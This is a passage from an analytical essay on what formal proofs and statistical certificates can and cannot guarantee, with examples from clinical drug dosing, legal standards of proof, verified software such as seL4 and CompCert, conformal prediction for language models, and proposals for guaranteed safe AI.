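In a hypothetical clinical answer, the thresholds are 0.7 for support and 0.5 for contradiction. The claim that an allergy check found the drug safe scores 0.45 for support and 0.71 for contradiction, so it is contradicted, and the records give a reason to reject it. The claim about the follow-up schedule scores 0.30 for support and 0.20 for contradiction, which meets neither threshold, so it is unknown and the records leave open whether it is true.

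Some fact-checking programs search a large database for a chain of links between, say, a person and an employer, and treat the lack of a chain as a sign that the claim is false. Kekatos and colleagues object that such databases are incomplete, so a missing link is not evidence that the claim is false. The inference does work for a complete list, such as the final passenger list of a flight. But a blank entry in an allergy list could mean either that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked.

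A missing record can also make a false claim look well supported. Two hospitals could hold the same records for the man even though his creatinine differs between them. In the first, it is still 0.8 and he has had no test since the old one. In the second, it has risen to 1.8, but this morning's result was lost. A program that examines only those records must either approve the dose in both hospitals or refuse it in both.

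Serial numbers can expose some missing laboratory results. If a patient's results run 41, 42, 44, somebody can see that 43 is missing. But nobody can tell from the numbers that 45 is missing, and the dose depends on the latest result. Even the simple premise "this is his latest result" is a claim that no later one exists.

The hospital has to look beyond the records it already holds. Kekatos and colleagues propose a "coverage contract", which states that a system has considered every qualifying document in a declared set of sources up to a stated time. A separate monitor would watch for violations. For example, the hospital could promise to consider every creatinine result in its own laboratory's database up to the moment of certification. This would catch the new test unless another hospital had carried it out. Kekatos and colleagues think completeness over the open web is the wrong target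 because nobody could establish it. They found no completeness guarantee for evidence in the 121 works they reviewed, only 30 of which apply formal or certifiable methods directly to fact-checking and related problems.

### Testing whether a program can judge support

Koomullil tested his method on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. A language model wrote short answers from the passages that contain the necessary facts. Koomullil then used models to alter one claim in each of 300 answers, for example by negating it or swapping a name. Three models judged each altered claim, and in 264 cases at least two of them found that it contradicted the passages.

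The system released an answer only if at least half of its claims, by weight, were supported and at most 5% were contradicted or contested. It blocked all 264 altered answers. It also blocked 13 of 203 unaltered answers (6.4%). Because all the altered answers were already blocked, raising the support requirement to 90% only increased the share of unaltered answers blocked, to 22.7%.

The system blocked 6.4% of the unaltered answers when the model read the passages together, but 35.0% when it scored each passage separately. For example, if one passage names a film's director and another gives that director's birthplace, neither alone supports a claim about where the film's director was born, so the system classes the claim as unknown unless the model reads both passages together.

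The perfect catch rate probably overstates how well the method works. The test excluded the 36 alterations that failed to convince the panel, and some of them may have been subtle contradictions. Koomullil also reworded three of his six hypotheses after earlier runs, as he discloses. A simpler check that looked only for contradictions did nearly as well, catching 97.7% of the altered answers and blocking 4.4% of the others.

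The test also supplied the right passages by design. If they had been false, an answer that agreed with them would still have passed. Koomullil acknowledges that a system that retrieves propaganda will produce well-supported propaganda, and that his methods can't detect a stable error that agrees with a corrupted collection of documents.

Rereading the passages has a similar limit, which Li and colleagues state precisely for majority votes. Suppose a bias shared across readings makes the model usually give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions, while on the rest it is more often right than wrong. If the readings are otherwise independent, adding more moves the majority vote's error rate towards 5%, not zero. Sources can also share an error, as when ten websites copy one mistaken report.

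### Conclusions that survive the loss of a source

Yang (2026), in *Minimum-Cost Robust Evidence Certificates for Horn Reasoning under Correlated Source Failures*, addresses sources that fail together. Each record depends on one or more "domains", such as a publisher or a hosting service. If a domain fails, every record that depends on it disappears. A set of records $C$ is a $k$-robust certificate for a conclusion $q$ if, for every set $F$ of at most $k$ failed domains,

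$$q \in \mathrm{Cl}(X(C, F)).$$

Here $X(C,F)$ contains the trusted facts and the claims in the surviving records, and $\mathrm{Cl}$ is again the closure under the rules. In words, the conclusion must still follow no matter which $k$ domains fail.

In Yang's example, a company may release software if any two of three checks succeed. Each check comes from a different domain and costs 1 unit to include. A separate attestation from a fourth domain is enough by itself but costs 3 units.

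| Failures to survive | Cheapest set of records | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any two checks | 2 |
| 1 | All three checks | 3 |
| 2 | All three checks and the attestation | 6 |

(Yang gives the last cost as 5, but the stated prices add up to 6.)

The three checks allow three proofs, one from A and B, one from A and C, and one from B and C. No single failure breaks all three proofs, but any two of them share a domain, so a rule that required fully separate proofs would reject the certificate. Yang proves that the number of failures needed to defeat a conclusion is always the size of the smallest set of domains that touches every proof. In this case, that number is two.

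In Yang's synthetic tests, an algorithm based on this idea found a certificate and proved that it had the minimum cost in 92.1% of cases, compared with 31.5% for a method that looked for separate proofs. The minimum-cost ordinary justifications, chosen without regard to failures, did not pass the robustness check in 95.8% of cases.

Copies from the same domain add no robustness. The value of 0.8 might appear in the man's chart, a discharge letter and a referral, but all three come from one blood test. Two laboratories that tested him three months ago would look independent unless somebody thought to treat the date as a shared cause of failure.

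Yang describes the guarantee as "formal entailment relative to a trust boundary, not objective truth". In this model, a failed source only stops reporting and never contradicts the others, so conflicting reports, such as 0.8 and 1.8, need a different theory.

Even so, robustness gives some protection against false records. If at most $k$ domains contain any falsehoods, and the rules and trusted facts are correct, then the conclusion would still follow with those domains removed. Everything left is true, so the conclusion is true, even if nobody knows which domains contain the falsehoods.

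Suppose each check is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that two checks are both right is then 0.9025, and the probability that at least two of three are right is 0.993. But if all three copy from a single database that is wrong 5% of the time, the second probability falls to 0.95. The certificate would look the same in either case if whoever assigned the domains didn't know about the database.

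### How fields set their own standards

A premise can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. Koomullil suggests, as illustrative starting points, that a system should require 70% support for ordinary business questions, 90% for legal research and 95% for clinical use. He also sets maximum ages, from 30 days for business questions to 24 hours for clinical ones.

Sometimes a field has to decide what a claim means before anyone can look for evidence. Kekatos and colleagues give the example "Unemployment fell by 10% in Cyprus during 2025." A checker needs to know which population, period and measure the speaker meant. If the rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%, that would be a relative fall of 10% but a drop of only half a percentage point. The checker also needs to know which revision of the data to use, because a claim that is true on the first published figures may be false on the revised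 ones.

Checking a financial claim's arithmetic is easier than checking whether the underlying figures are true. Kekatos and colleagues cite VeriFin, a system that checks financial claims against companies' filed data. It accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while other methods accepted between 6 and 92. But it would presumably accept a false claim that matched a company's false accounts.

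Professional fact-checkers mostly compare claims with sources they already accept, and each organisation has its own rules for verdicts. One uses a six-point scale, while another uses a five-point scale that ends in "uncheckable". There is no agreed way to convert between them, so two organisations could agree on all the evidence and still publish different verdicts.

Medicine has a more uniform system. Many panels that write clinical guidelines use GRADE, which rates the certainty of a body of evidence about an outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are at risk of bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or involve different patients or treatments from those in question. They also lower it if unfavourable studies have probably gone unpublished. They can raise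 it for observational studies, for example when the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

One premise of the dosing system is that the standard dose is safe for patients whose clearance is at least 30 mL/min. Suppose the supporting trials excluded everyone over 75. A GRADE panel might then lower its rating of the evidence for a patient of 80. A checker could confirm that the panel had recorded "moderate", but not that this was the right rating, because GRADE relies on judgements about which careful reviewers can disagree.

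Courts also use graded standards. In most civil cases in common-law countries, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil matters in the United States require "clear and convincing" evidence. Criminal convictions require proof beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. The ordinary civil standard looks easiest to turn into a certificate, since a checker can confirm that a probability is above one half.

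### The gatecrasher case

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen questioned this reading of the civil standard in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In his example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo but only 499 of them paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody has any evidence about whether a particular spectator paid. If the organisers sue one spectator, the probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. The premises are true and the arithmetic is trivial, so the certificate could hardly be better, but Cohen thought it plainly unjust to make the man pay.

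If the head count is enough to win against one spectator, it is enough to win against all of them. The organisers could then collect 1,000 fees when only 501 people owe anything.

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that the evidence lacks a suitable causal connection to what the man did. If a witness saw him climb the fence, his climbing caused what the witness saw, whereas the head count would have changed by only one if he had paid. In Cohen's example that change would lower the probability to one half, but with 900 gatecrashers it would hardly matter. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher added in 2012 that if courts hold spectators liable on the head count alone, a spectator has less reason to pay, because paying doesn't protect him from liability.

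Defenders of the probability rule can reply that it produces fewer mistakes. If a court rules against every spectator, it is wrong 499 times, and if it rules for every spectator, it is wrong 501 times. That gain is trivial, but with 900 gatecrashers the court would be wrong 100 times if it ruled against everyone and 900 times if it ruled for everyone. Ordinary evidence is uncertain too. A court that accepts a witness who is right 80% of the time, but rejects a head count that is right 90% of the time, seems to be choosing the less accurate method. Courts also rely on DNA matches, which are persuasive largely because of statistics about how rare a profile is.

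The legal scholar David Kaye defended the rule in 1979 while denying that the organisers should win. Organisers can usually produce better evidence than a head count, such as testimony from the person at the gate. If they don't, a court may reasonably suspect that the better evidence would hurt their case, and put the probability of their claim below one half. This probably explains many real cases, but it doesn't answer Cohen, who stipulated that no better evidence exists.

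Courts have ruled differently on related questions. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a Massachusetts driver said that a bus had forced her off the road at night, and the defendant ran the only licensed bus line on that street. The court held that this wasn't enough, even if the mathematical chances somewhat favoured her. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), however, the Supreme Court of California allowed claims against several makers of a harmful drug when the victim couldn't identify whose product had injured her. Each company's liability depended on its market share. At the rodeo, a similar rule would charge every spectator 50.1% of the fee. The organisers would receive the 501 fees they are owed, but every spectator would pay the wrong amount.

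A certified probability slightly above one half probably shouldn't be enough to hold one person liable for what he did. Imposing liability at 0.501 prevents very few errors, and it makes no difference to the outcome that an honest spectator paid. The case for refusing to impose liability gets weaker as the probability rises, because refusing then leaves many more valid claims unpaid.

Courts are reluctant to hold a person liable on the basis of statistics about groups, but doctors use such statistics to treat individuals every day. GRADE gives its highest starting rating to randomised trials, which produce statistics of this kind. The difference is that a doctor wants to know what is likely to help a patient, whereas a court decides whether to hold somebody responsible for a past act. Under Jülich's rule with a threshold of 0.5, a system could correctly assert that the probability of non-payment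 is above one half, but a regime for courts would also have to specify which kinds of evidence may establish liability.

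## Whether the formal model fits the world

Suppose the 80-year-old man's creatinine really is 0.8 mg/dL, as this morning's blood test found. All the premises about him are true, and the formula gives a clearance of 62.5 mL/min. But he has lost much of his muscle after a year in bed. Muscle produces creatinine, so his blood contains little of it even if his kidneys work badly. A direct measurement might show a clearance of 28 mL/min.

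Cockcroft and Gault published their formula in 1976, based on data from 249 men. It uses age and weight to estimate how much creatinine someone produces, which works well enough for most people but not for a man whose muscles have wasted away. It also assumes the creatinine level is steady. If a patient's kidneys failed overnight, the level would take a day or more to rise, and the next morning's result would still look normal.

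The formula is a model of what kidneys do. Any proof about a physical system is likewise a proof about a model of it.

### Smith on models and the moon

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large group of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) sees no reason to think that a proof that the software was correct would have prevented the false alarm. The designers hadn't thought of the moon, so they would probably have left it out of the specification as well as the program.

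Smith pictures a model between the program and the world. The program that runs traffic lights, for instance, may rely on a model in which every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, but many bicycles don't. Logicians have a precise theory of how programs and descriptions relate to a model, but Smith complained that nobody had a theory of how the model relates to the world.

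A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program will satisfy the specification. Smith pointed out that the program and the specification are both formal descriptions written in terms of the same model, so he wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" rather than "correctness". If both descriptions leave out the same thing, the proof still succeeds. Smith nevertheless thought such proofs useful, because people who try to construct one have to spell out their model and often find bugs.

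A longer specification helps only up to a point. Smith imagines ordering a refrigerator that must stay between 3 and 6 degrees. The buyer also wants it to be solid, quiet and lighter than a ton, but probably won't think to write all of this down. The supplier doesn't want complaints from a customer who has put a working toaster inside. A model has to leave out most of the world to be usable, so it will always omit something that could matter.

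According to Smith, simulation has the same weakness because a simulator is also built from a model. He put more trust in experience with the system in actual use, where mismatches between the model and the world can show up, and called a proof "at best added insurance".

This argument shows that a proof can't establish that a model fits the world, but not that models usually fit badly. Smith grants that some subjects, such as warehouse stock, are regular enough to model fairly well.

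### Fetzer's stronger claim

The philosopher James Fetzer thought the problem went deeper than poor models. In *Program verification* (1988), he argued that algorithms are logical structures, so people can prove things about them, whereas programs are causal models of those structures. A running program makes a physical machine do things, and we learn how physical machines behave only from experience. He concluded that completely reliable verification of programs is "not even a theoretical possibility".

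Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, was criticized for writing in 1969 that "purely deductive reasoning" could in principle reveal all the consequences of running a program. Barwise repeated the quotation in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, and the mathematician Richard Dudley then pointed out that it left out the words "in any given environment". Barwise replied that the missing words don't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them, and Hoare's claim is plausible only for the description.

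Ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) answered Fetzer with a furious letter, *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused him of attacking a parody of their field, since researchers had carefully described the limits of proof in their papers and nobody had promised absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied below the letter that the methods that apply to causal systems are all inconclusive.

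Barwise reports a better reply by the computer scientists Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith). Engineers can model a computer down to its logic gates. A physical AND gate doesn't always behave like the mathematical function "and", but the difference is small enough to ignore for most purposes. Anyone who rejects such a model because it is only a model would have to reject physics too. Barwise himself treats verification as applied mathematics. He considers a theorem about a model of a computer no worse than a theorem about a model of the solar system, if the evidence for the two models is equally good. For computers the evidence usually is good, because people understand the machines they build. He thinks a computer's surroundings are much harder to model, and writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" compared with modelling a program's users.

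Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that nobody can prove anything about a running program. Every real program on every real machine meets a specification that is true whatever happens, such as "the program stops or it doesn't", and the proof takes one step. But such a specification is useless. A useful specification rules something out, and a cracked chip might do what it rules out. We need evidence about the chip to exclude that possibility.

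The two sides now agree more than the letters suggest. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety, was one of the ten signers of the letter against Fetzer. In a later column, quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", which is almost exactly Smith's phrase. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, strongly criticizes Fetzer but agrees that people who verify a system must deal with every assumption, though not necessarily by formal proof. For example, those who verify a secure design typically assume that nobody can break the encryption.

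Fetzer was right that a proof doesn't make anyone certain about a machine. He also accepted, as a summary of his view, that there is little to gain from trying to guarantee that programs are reliable, but this doesn't follow. If a proof removes the errors in reasoning, only assumptions remain, and people can test them.

### Why a good match with the data isn't enough

Testing a model is difficult too, a problem Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz examined in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). Government agencies were using computer models of groundwater to judge whether buried nuclear waste would stay in place, and some described those models as verified or validated.

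Oreskes and her co-authors argued that one can verify only a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, in which everything relevant is given. An aquifer is an open system because nobody has sampled all the rock, and future rainfall or earthquakes may change how the water moves.

Matching past observations doesn't prove the model right, because a different model might match them equally well. Groundwater moves at a speed of roughly

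$$v = \frac{K \times i}{n},$$

where $K$ measures how easily the rock lets water through, $i$ is the slope of the water table, and $n$ is the share of the rock that consists of connected pores. Suppose that the slope is 0.01 and a dye takes 200 days to travel 100 metres, so $v$ is 0.5 metres a day. A model with $K = 10$ metres a day and $n = 0.2$ fits this perfectly. So does a model with $K = 15$ and $n = 0.3$. But the amount of water that flows through each square metre of rock is $K \times i$, which is 50% greater in the second model. Someone who wants to know how much contaminated water will reach a river can't choose between them by repeating the dye test.

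Errors in a model can also cancel each other out in the available data but not under new conditions. Oreskes and her co-authors concluded that observations can confirm a model to a greater or lesser degree but never verify it. Successful predictions are stronger evidence for a model when rival models would have predicted something else. The dosing formula's record with ordinary patients is little evidence of how accurate it would be for a bedridden man, because a formula that ignored muscle loss and one that allowed for it would have done equally well with ordinary patients.

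Computers are much closer to closed systems than aquifers are, because engineers choose a computer's parts and can shut out many disturbances. Verification should therefore work better inside a computer than where the computer interacts with the outside world, and the record of verified software supports this.

### Where verified systems broke

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three verified systems in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). In a distributed system, several computers work together and have to agree on shared data even when some of them crash. The team found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results:

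- 11 were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the tools that ran the verification.

In one system, the proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but the connecting code used a protocol that sometimes does.

The team found no bugs in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. These rules are notoriously easy to get wrong, and the team found protocol bugs among the reported faults of similar unverified systems. The proofs apparently prevented such bugs in the part of the systems they covered.

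The best-known verified program is probably seL4, a small operating system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and devices. Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced in 2009 that they had proved that its 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. That was far more than the few hundred lines that Smith had given as the state of the art in 1985. The team also publishes what the proof takes for granted, including the following:

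| Assumption | What could make it false |
|---|---|
| The short passages written directly in machine instructions are correct | A programming mistake in one of them |
| The hardware behaves as its manual describes | A design fault, overheating or tampering |
| The start-up code leaves the machine in the right state | An error before the kernel takes over |
| Devices that can write straight to memory are switched off or trusted | A faulty network card that overwrites the kernel's data |

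The original list also included the compiler, which translates C into machine instructions. The team later took it off the list for some processors by proving that the translated code matches the C. The proofs that seL4 keeps programs' secrets apart still don't cover what one program can learn from how long another takes. Spectre, a weakness that researchers disclosed in 2018, causes many processors to leak secrets through timing, but it doesn't invalidate those proofs.

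If its assumptions hold, the proof rules out whole classes of attack, such as those that make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. While working on the proof, the team also found 144 defects in code it had already tested. In a later project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, professional attackers started with full control of one non-critical part of a helicopter's seL4-based mission computer and failed to break into the rest.

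Compilers provide a more direct comparison. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested a range of C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 bugs. They tested CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, for about six years of processor time and never found its verified part producing wrong code. The few errors they found in CompCert came from parts the proof didn't cover.

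A model can also fail because of an unstated assumption. When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network that uses the WPA2 security standard, the phone and the network exchange four messages to agree on a fresh key. Researchers proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms who is taking part. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that attackers could still decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The proved properties remained true, but the model didn't describe when a device starts using the key. An attacker could make many devices start using the same key again, which reset a counter whose values must never repeat if the encryption is to be secure.

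If a proof's assumptions are published, as seL4's are, users can check them before relying on the proof. A published list wouldn't have helped with WPA2 unless someone had thought to include when the key is installed.

Designers can reduce this risk by keeping the verified part small and separate. *Positioning Verification in the Context of Software/System Certification* (Bender, Maibaum and colleagues, 2011) describes the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario, where the software that shuts down the reactor runs separately from the software that controls it. Engineers verified all of the shutdown code, which was tens of thousands of lines long, and held the half-million lines of control code to a lower standard. A shutdown system also has a much simpler job, so its model has to cover less of the world. Even so, Bender and colleagues stress that the proof was only one part of the safety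 case the regulators examined.

### Guarantees that hold on average

Some certificates guarantee only that outputs will be right at a certain rate. That guarantee still depends on a model, but the model describes which cases will arise.

Jülich allows conformal prediction as a substitute for strict bounds. Suppose the hospital directly measures the clearance of 99 patients and compares each result with the formula's estimate. If the 90th smallest of the 99 errors is 15 mL/min, the hospital reports the formula's estimate for each new patient plus or minus 15 mL/min.

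If the new patient is exchangeable with the first 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients was equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, and ties can only raise that chance. The hospital can promise that at least 90% of such ranges will contain the true clearance however bad the formula is, though a worse formula makes the ranges wider.

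But the promise is about the average. Suppose that 80% of patients have ordinary muscle and the range is right for 95% of them, while the other 20% are frail and it is right for only 70% of them. Overall coverage is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90.$$

The hospital has kept its promise, yet the range is wrong for nearly a third of the frail patients. If the hospital uses the system on a ward where half the patients are frail, coverage falls to 82.5%, although the software hasn't changed and every calculation is still correct.

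The hospital could calibrate the two groups separately, if it has enough measurements from frail patients and knows that frailty is what matters. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee 90% for every kind of patient unless it gives ranges too wide to be useful.

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the idea to language models in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024). Their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a confidence score, and deletes those below a threshold. They set the threshold using answers whose claims people have already marked as right or wrong. The method can then guarantee, for example, that at least 90% of the shortened answers will contain no false claim. In their tests, they could set the guarantee between 80% and 90% and still keep most of the original text. An empty answer counts as correct, so a system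 with poor confidence scores can meet the guarantee by deleting most of its claims.

Deleting claims one at a time can break a chain of reasoning, because a correct step may depend on a deleted one. In *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues address this by graphing which steps depend on which and keeping a step only if the steps that support it are also kept. On mathematical problems, they reached 90% factuality under this stricter standard while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

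Both guarantees depend on the judgments of the people who marked the claims, and both hold only if future questions resemble the calibration questions. If a company calibrates its system on questions about famous people and its customers ask about their neighbours, the 90% guarantee no longer applies, and nobody will notice unless someone keeps marking answers.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that regulators require a statistical certificate before companies deploy high-risk AI systems. An authority would set an acceptable failure rate, $\delta$, and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand. A tool called RoMA would then apply random disturbances to an input and each time record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It would fit a bell curve to these scores and use the curve to calculate the probability of a failure. A second tool,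 gRoMA, would average the results over many inputs and add a margin of error.

Requiring the authority to state the failure rate and the conditions in public is a real improvement on a vague claim of safety. But Levy and Perl illustrate the method with an automatic braking system and a $\delta$ of $10^{-9}$, borrowed from aviation, and the statistics can't support such a small number. On a bell curve, a chance of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average. A few thousand samples will contain nothing so extreme, so the certificate depends on the shape of the curve in a region where nobody has any data. For the average over inputs, they propose a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, by which a margin of $\delta$ at 99% confidence requires

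$$n = \frac{\ln 100}{2\delta^2} \approx 2.3 \times 10^{18}$$

images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. The tool could still be useful for certifying a failure rate of 1%, for which the same formula gives about 23,000 images.

Levy and Perl also report a case in which the estimate was accurate but the guarantee didn't apply. When researchers added random typing errors to a language model's input, the confidence scores often didn't follow a bell curve, so RoMA could not certify anything. Its estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values.

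### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to prove things about AI and the world comes from David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They propose three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

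The guarantee may be a probability, such as less than a one-in-a-million chance of a certain harm. Dalrymple and his co-authors acknowledge it holds only relative to the world model, and they want that model to represent its own uncertainty. They argue that this would still be much better than the usual approach of testing a system and hoping its behaviour carries over to new situations. Outsiders can at least inspect an explicit model.

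Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His central objection, like Smith's, is that a proof concerns symbols and at best applies to a rough approximation of the physical world over a short time. He adds that the most feared threats, such as engineered diseases, involve systems far too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough. He doubts that AI will change this in time. He also argues that a proof about a physical device wouldn't guarantee that the device still matched its description, so inspectors would have to keep checking.

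Steve Omohundro, one of the proposal's co-authors, answered several of these points. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones with verification in mind. He also argued that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday life, and that engineering disciplines have reliable models built on them. His priority was narrower than Dickson supposed. He wanted software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak its keys, so that a hostile AI system couldn't break into them. He said that even an untrusted AI system could design such software and hardware, provided it supplied a proof that a trusted checker could verify.

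Knowing the basic laws is of limited help, because every level above them requires approximations that may not fit. Nobody predicts how water freezes under high pressure from particle physics alone. Scientists choose their approximations with the help of experiments on water, and they need different ones for glass fibres or transistors.

Omohundro's narrower aim is much more convincing, and seL4 shows that parts of it are feasible. But proving that a program keeps its own secrets is easier than proving that it does no harm elsewhere. Suppose an AI system sends a series of ordinary requests to somebody else's database, and the requests trigger an unknown bug. To rule this out, the world model would have to describe that database, including the bug, and every other system the requests might reach. A proof that a strand of DNA is harmless would need a similar description of the human body.

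Dickson's doubt about help from AI looks weaker now than it did in 2024, at least for the verifier. AI systems have since produced very long machine-checked proofs, including the one for the Navier–Stokes problem. Those proofs needed no world model, though, because they were about mathematics. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can build world models broad enough to cover the serious dangers and accurate enough to trust. The defenders have the stronger case when it comes to software and hardware that engineers design for the purpose, but Dickson has the stronger case on diseases, economies and people's reactions.

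### When a simulator's verdict counts as evidence

One way to get a broad world model is to train a neural network on recorded video to generate what would happen next. Developers of robots and self-driving cars increasingly test their software inside such networks. In a driving test, the software chooses an action, the network generates the next few seconds of video, and testers count the crashes at the end.

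In ordinary testing, engineers use a simulator that they have checked against physics to examine software that they don't yet trust. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) objects that with a learned simulator, they have no good reason to trust either one. The network has also learned mainly from human drivers, who seldom swerve across three lanes. If the software under test does so, the network's prediction of what follows may look realistic even if it is wrong.

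They propose a ladder of five levels, each of which requires the ones below it:

| Level | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The video looks realistic and stable |
| L1 | Different actions lead to suitably different results |
| L2 | Within declared conditions and a declared length of time, the results match real behaviour, and the simulator refuses cases outside those limits |
| L3 | When something goes wrong, people can tell whether the simulator or the driving software was at fault |
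| L4 | Within the declared conditions, success in the simulator predicts success on the road |

A verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4. This ladder is a serious attempt to provide what Smith found missing, a way to check the model against the world. It includes conformal prediction as one possible tool for spotting unfamiliar cases at L2.

Oefinger and colleagues tried the lower levels on two open driving simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, with 400 clips each. Vista's video was more realistic by the standard measure (a score of 151.3 against 159.4, where lower is better), so a developer choosing by appearance would have picked it, but it followed commands less reliably than Epona. When they commanded a particular manoeuvre, such as a left turn, Vista's video showed it 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing.

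They also measured how long, on average, the simulated car stayed within 1.8 metres (half the width of an American lane) of its commanded path. The average was 1.6 seconds in Vista and 3.2 seconds in Epona. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 22 metres in 1.6 seconds and 44 metres in 3.2 seconds. Both simulators were poor at starting and stopping, so a simulated test of emergency braking would rely on one of their weakest abilities.

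Two simulators are too few to show how often realism and obedience diverge. The program that identified the manoeuvres also misplaces the car by an average of 0.77 metres on real video, but its errors are too small to explain the whole difference between the simulators. Neither simulator fully reached L2, because the team didn't compare the simulators' behaviour with measured physics or test whether they could refuse unfamiliar cases. The team says that reliable general methods for L2 don't exist yet, and that the real-world failure data needed for L3 is scarce.

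For L4, they suggest measuring the correlation between simulated and real results. A high correlation would be enough to choose the better of two driving programs, but not to certify that one of them is safe. Suppose a simulator always shows half the true number of crashes. The correlation is perfect and the simulator ranks every program correctly, but a program with one simulated crash per million kilometres will have two on real roads.

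## Whether the certified quantity measures the right thing

For the bedridden man, the dosing system correctly certifies that the formula's result, 62.5 mL/min, is above 30. But the result is high partly because his muscles have wasted away, and it overstates how well his kidneys work.

Even simple addition can measure the wrong thing. Universal Credit, a British benefits system, took a claimant's monthly income to be the total wages that reached their account in a one-month window, which started when they made their claim. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) cites a Human Rights Watch report on claimants who had two paydays in the same window. If £1,000 arrived on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April, the system could put the person's monthly wage at £2,000 and reduce their benefit. A checker would have accepted a proof that the wages in the window came to £2,000, because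 that sum was correct.

### Construct validity

Jacobs and Wallach use the word "construct" for properties such as a teacher's effectiveness or the risk that someone will reoffend. People can't observe these directly, so they infer them from evidence such as test scores or arrests. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting number represents the property people want to measure. A patient's clearance is more concrete than a teacher's effectiveness, but the dosing formula also has to estimate it from something else.

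A measure can be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed, without being valid. The dosing formula is reliable because the same inputs always give the same result, but it will be wrong about the bedridden man every time. A model that infers teachers' effectiveness from pupils' test scores, by contrast, was unreliable. It gave Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

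Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The table applies them to the formula's result for this man.

| Aspect | Question | Answer for the bedridden man |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the result look plausible? | Yes, 62.5 is unremarkable at 80 |
| Content validity | Does the measure include everything relevant, and nothing else? | No, it leaves out his loss of muscle |
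| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures that people have good reason to trust? | No, a direct measurement might give 28 |
| Discriminant validity | Does it avoid tracking some other property? | No, it partly tracks muscle |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that didn't go into it? | No, the drug may build up in his blood unexpectedly |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the results support what people already know about the property? | One patient can't show this, but across many patients they probably do |
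| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the result? | He may get too high a dose |

Most of these answers would be favourable for a man with ordinary muscle. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that grade other models' outputs, and describes construct validity as dependent on context. Jacobs and Wallach write that it is "always a matter of degree", whereas a checker can only accept or reject.

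Two measures can share an error, just as two sources can. A second formula based on creatinine would probably also overstate the bedridden man's clearance. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Its scores would likely correlate with those of any other program that relies on arrests, even though police don't catch every offender and sometimes arrest innocent people.

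### Health-care costs as a measure of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that helps American health systems choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the program predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year. It used a year's insurance claims and no information about race.

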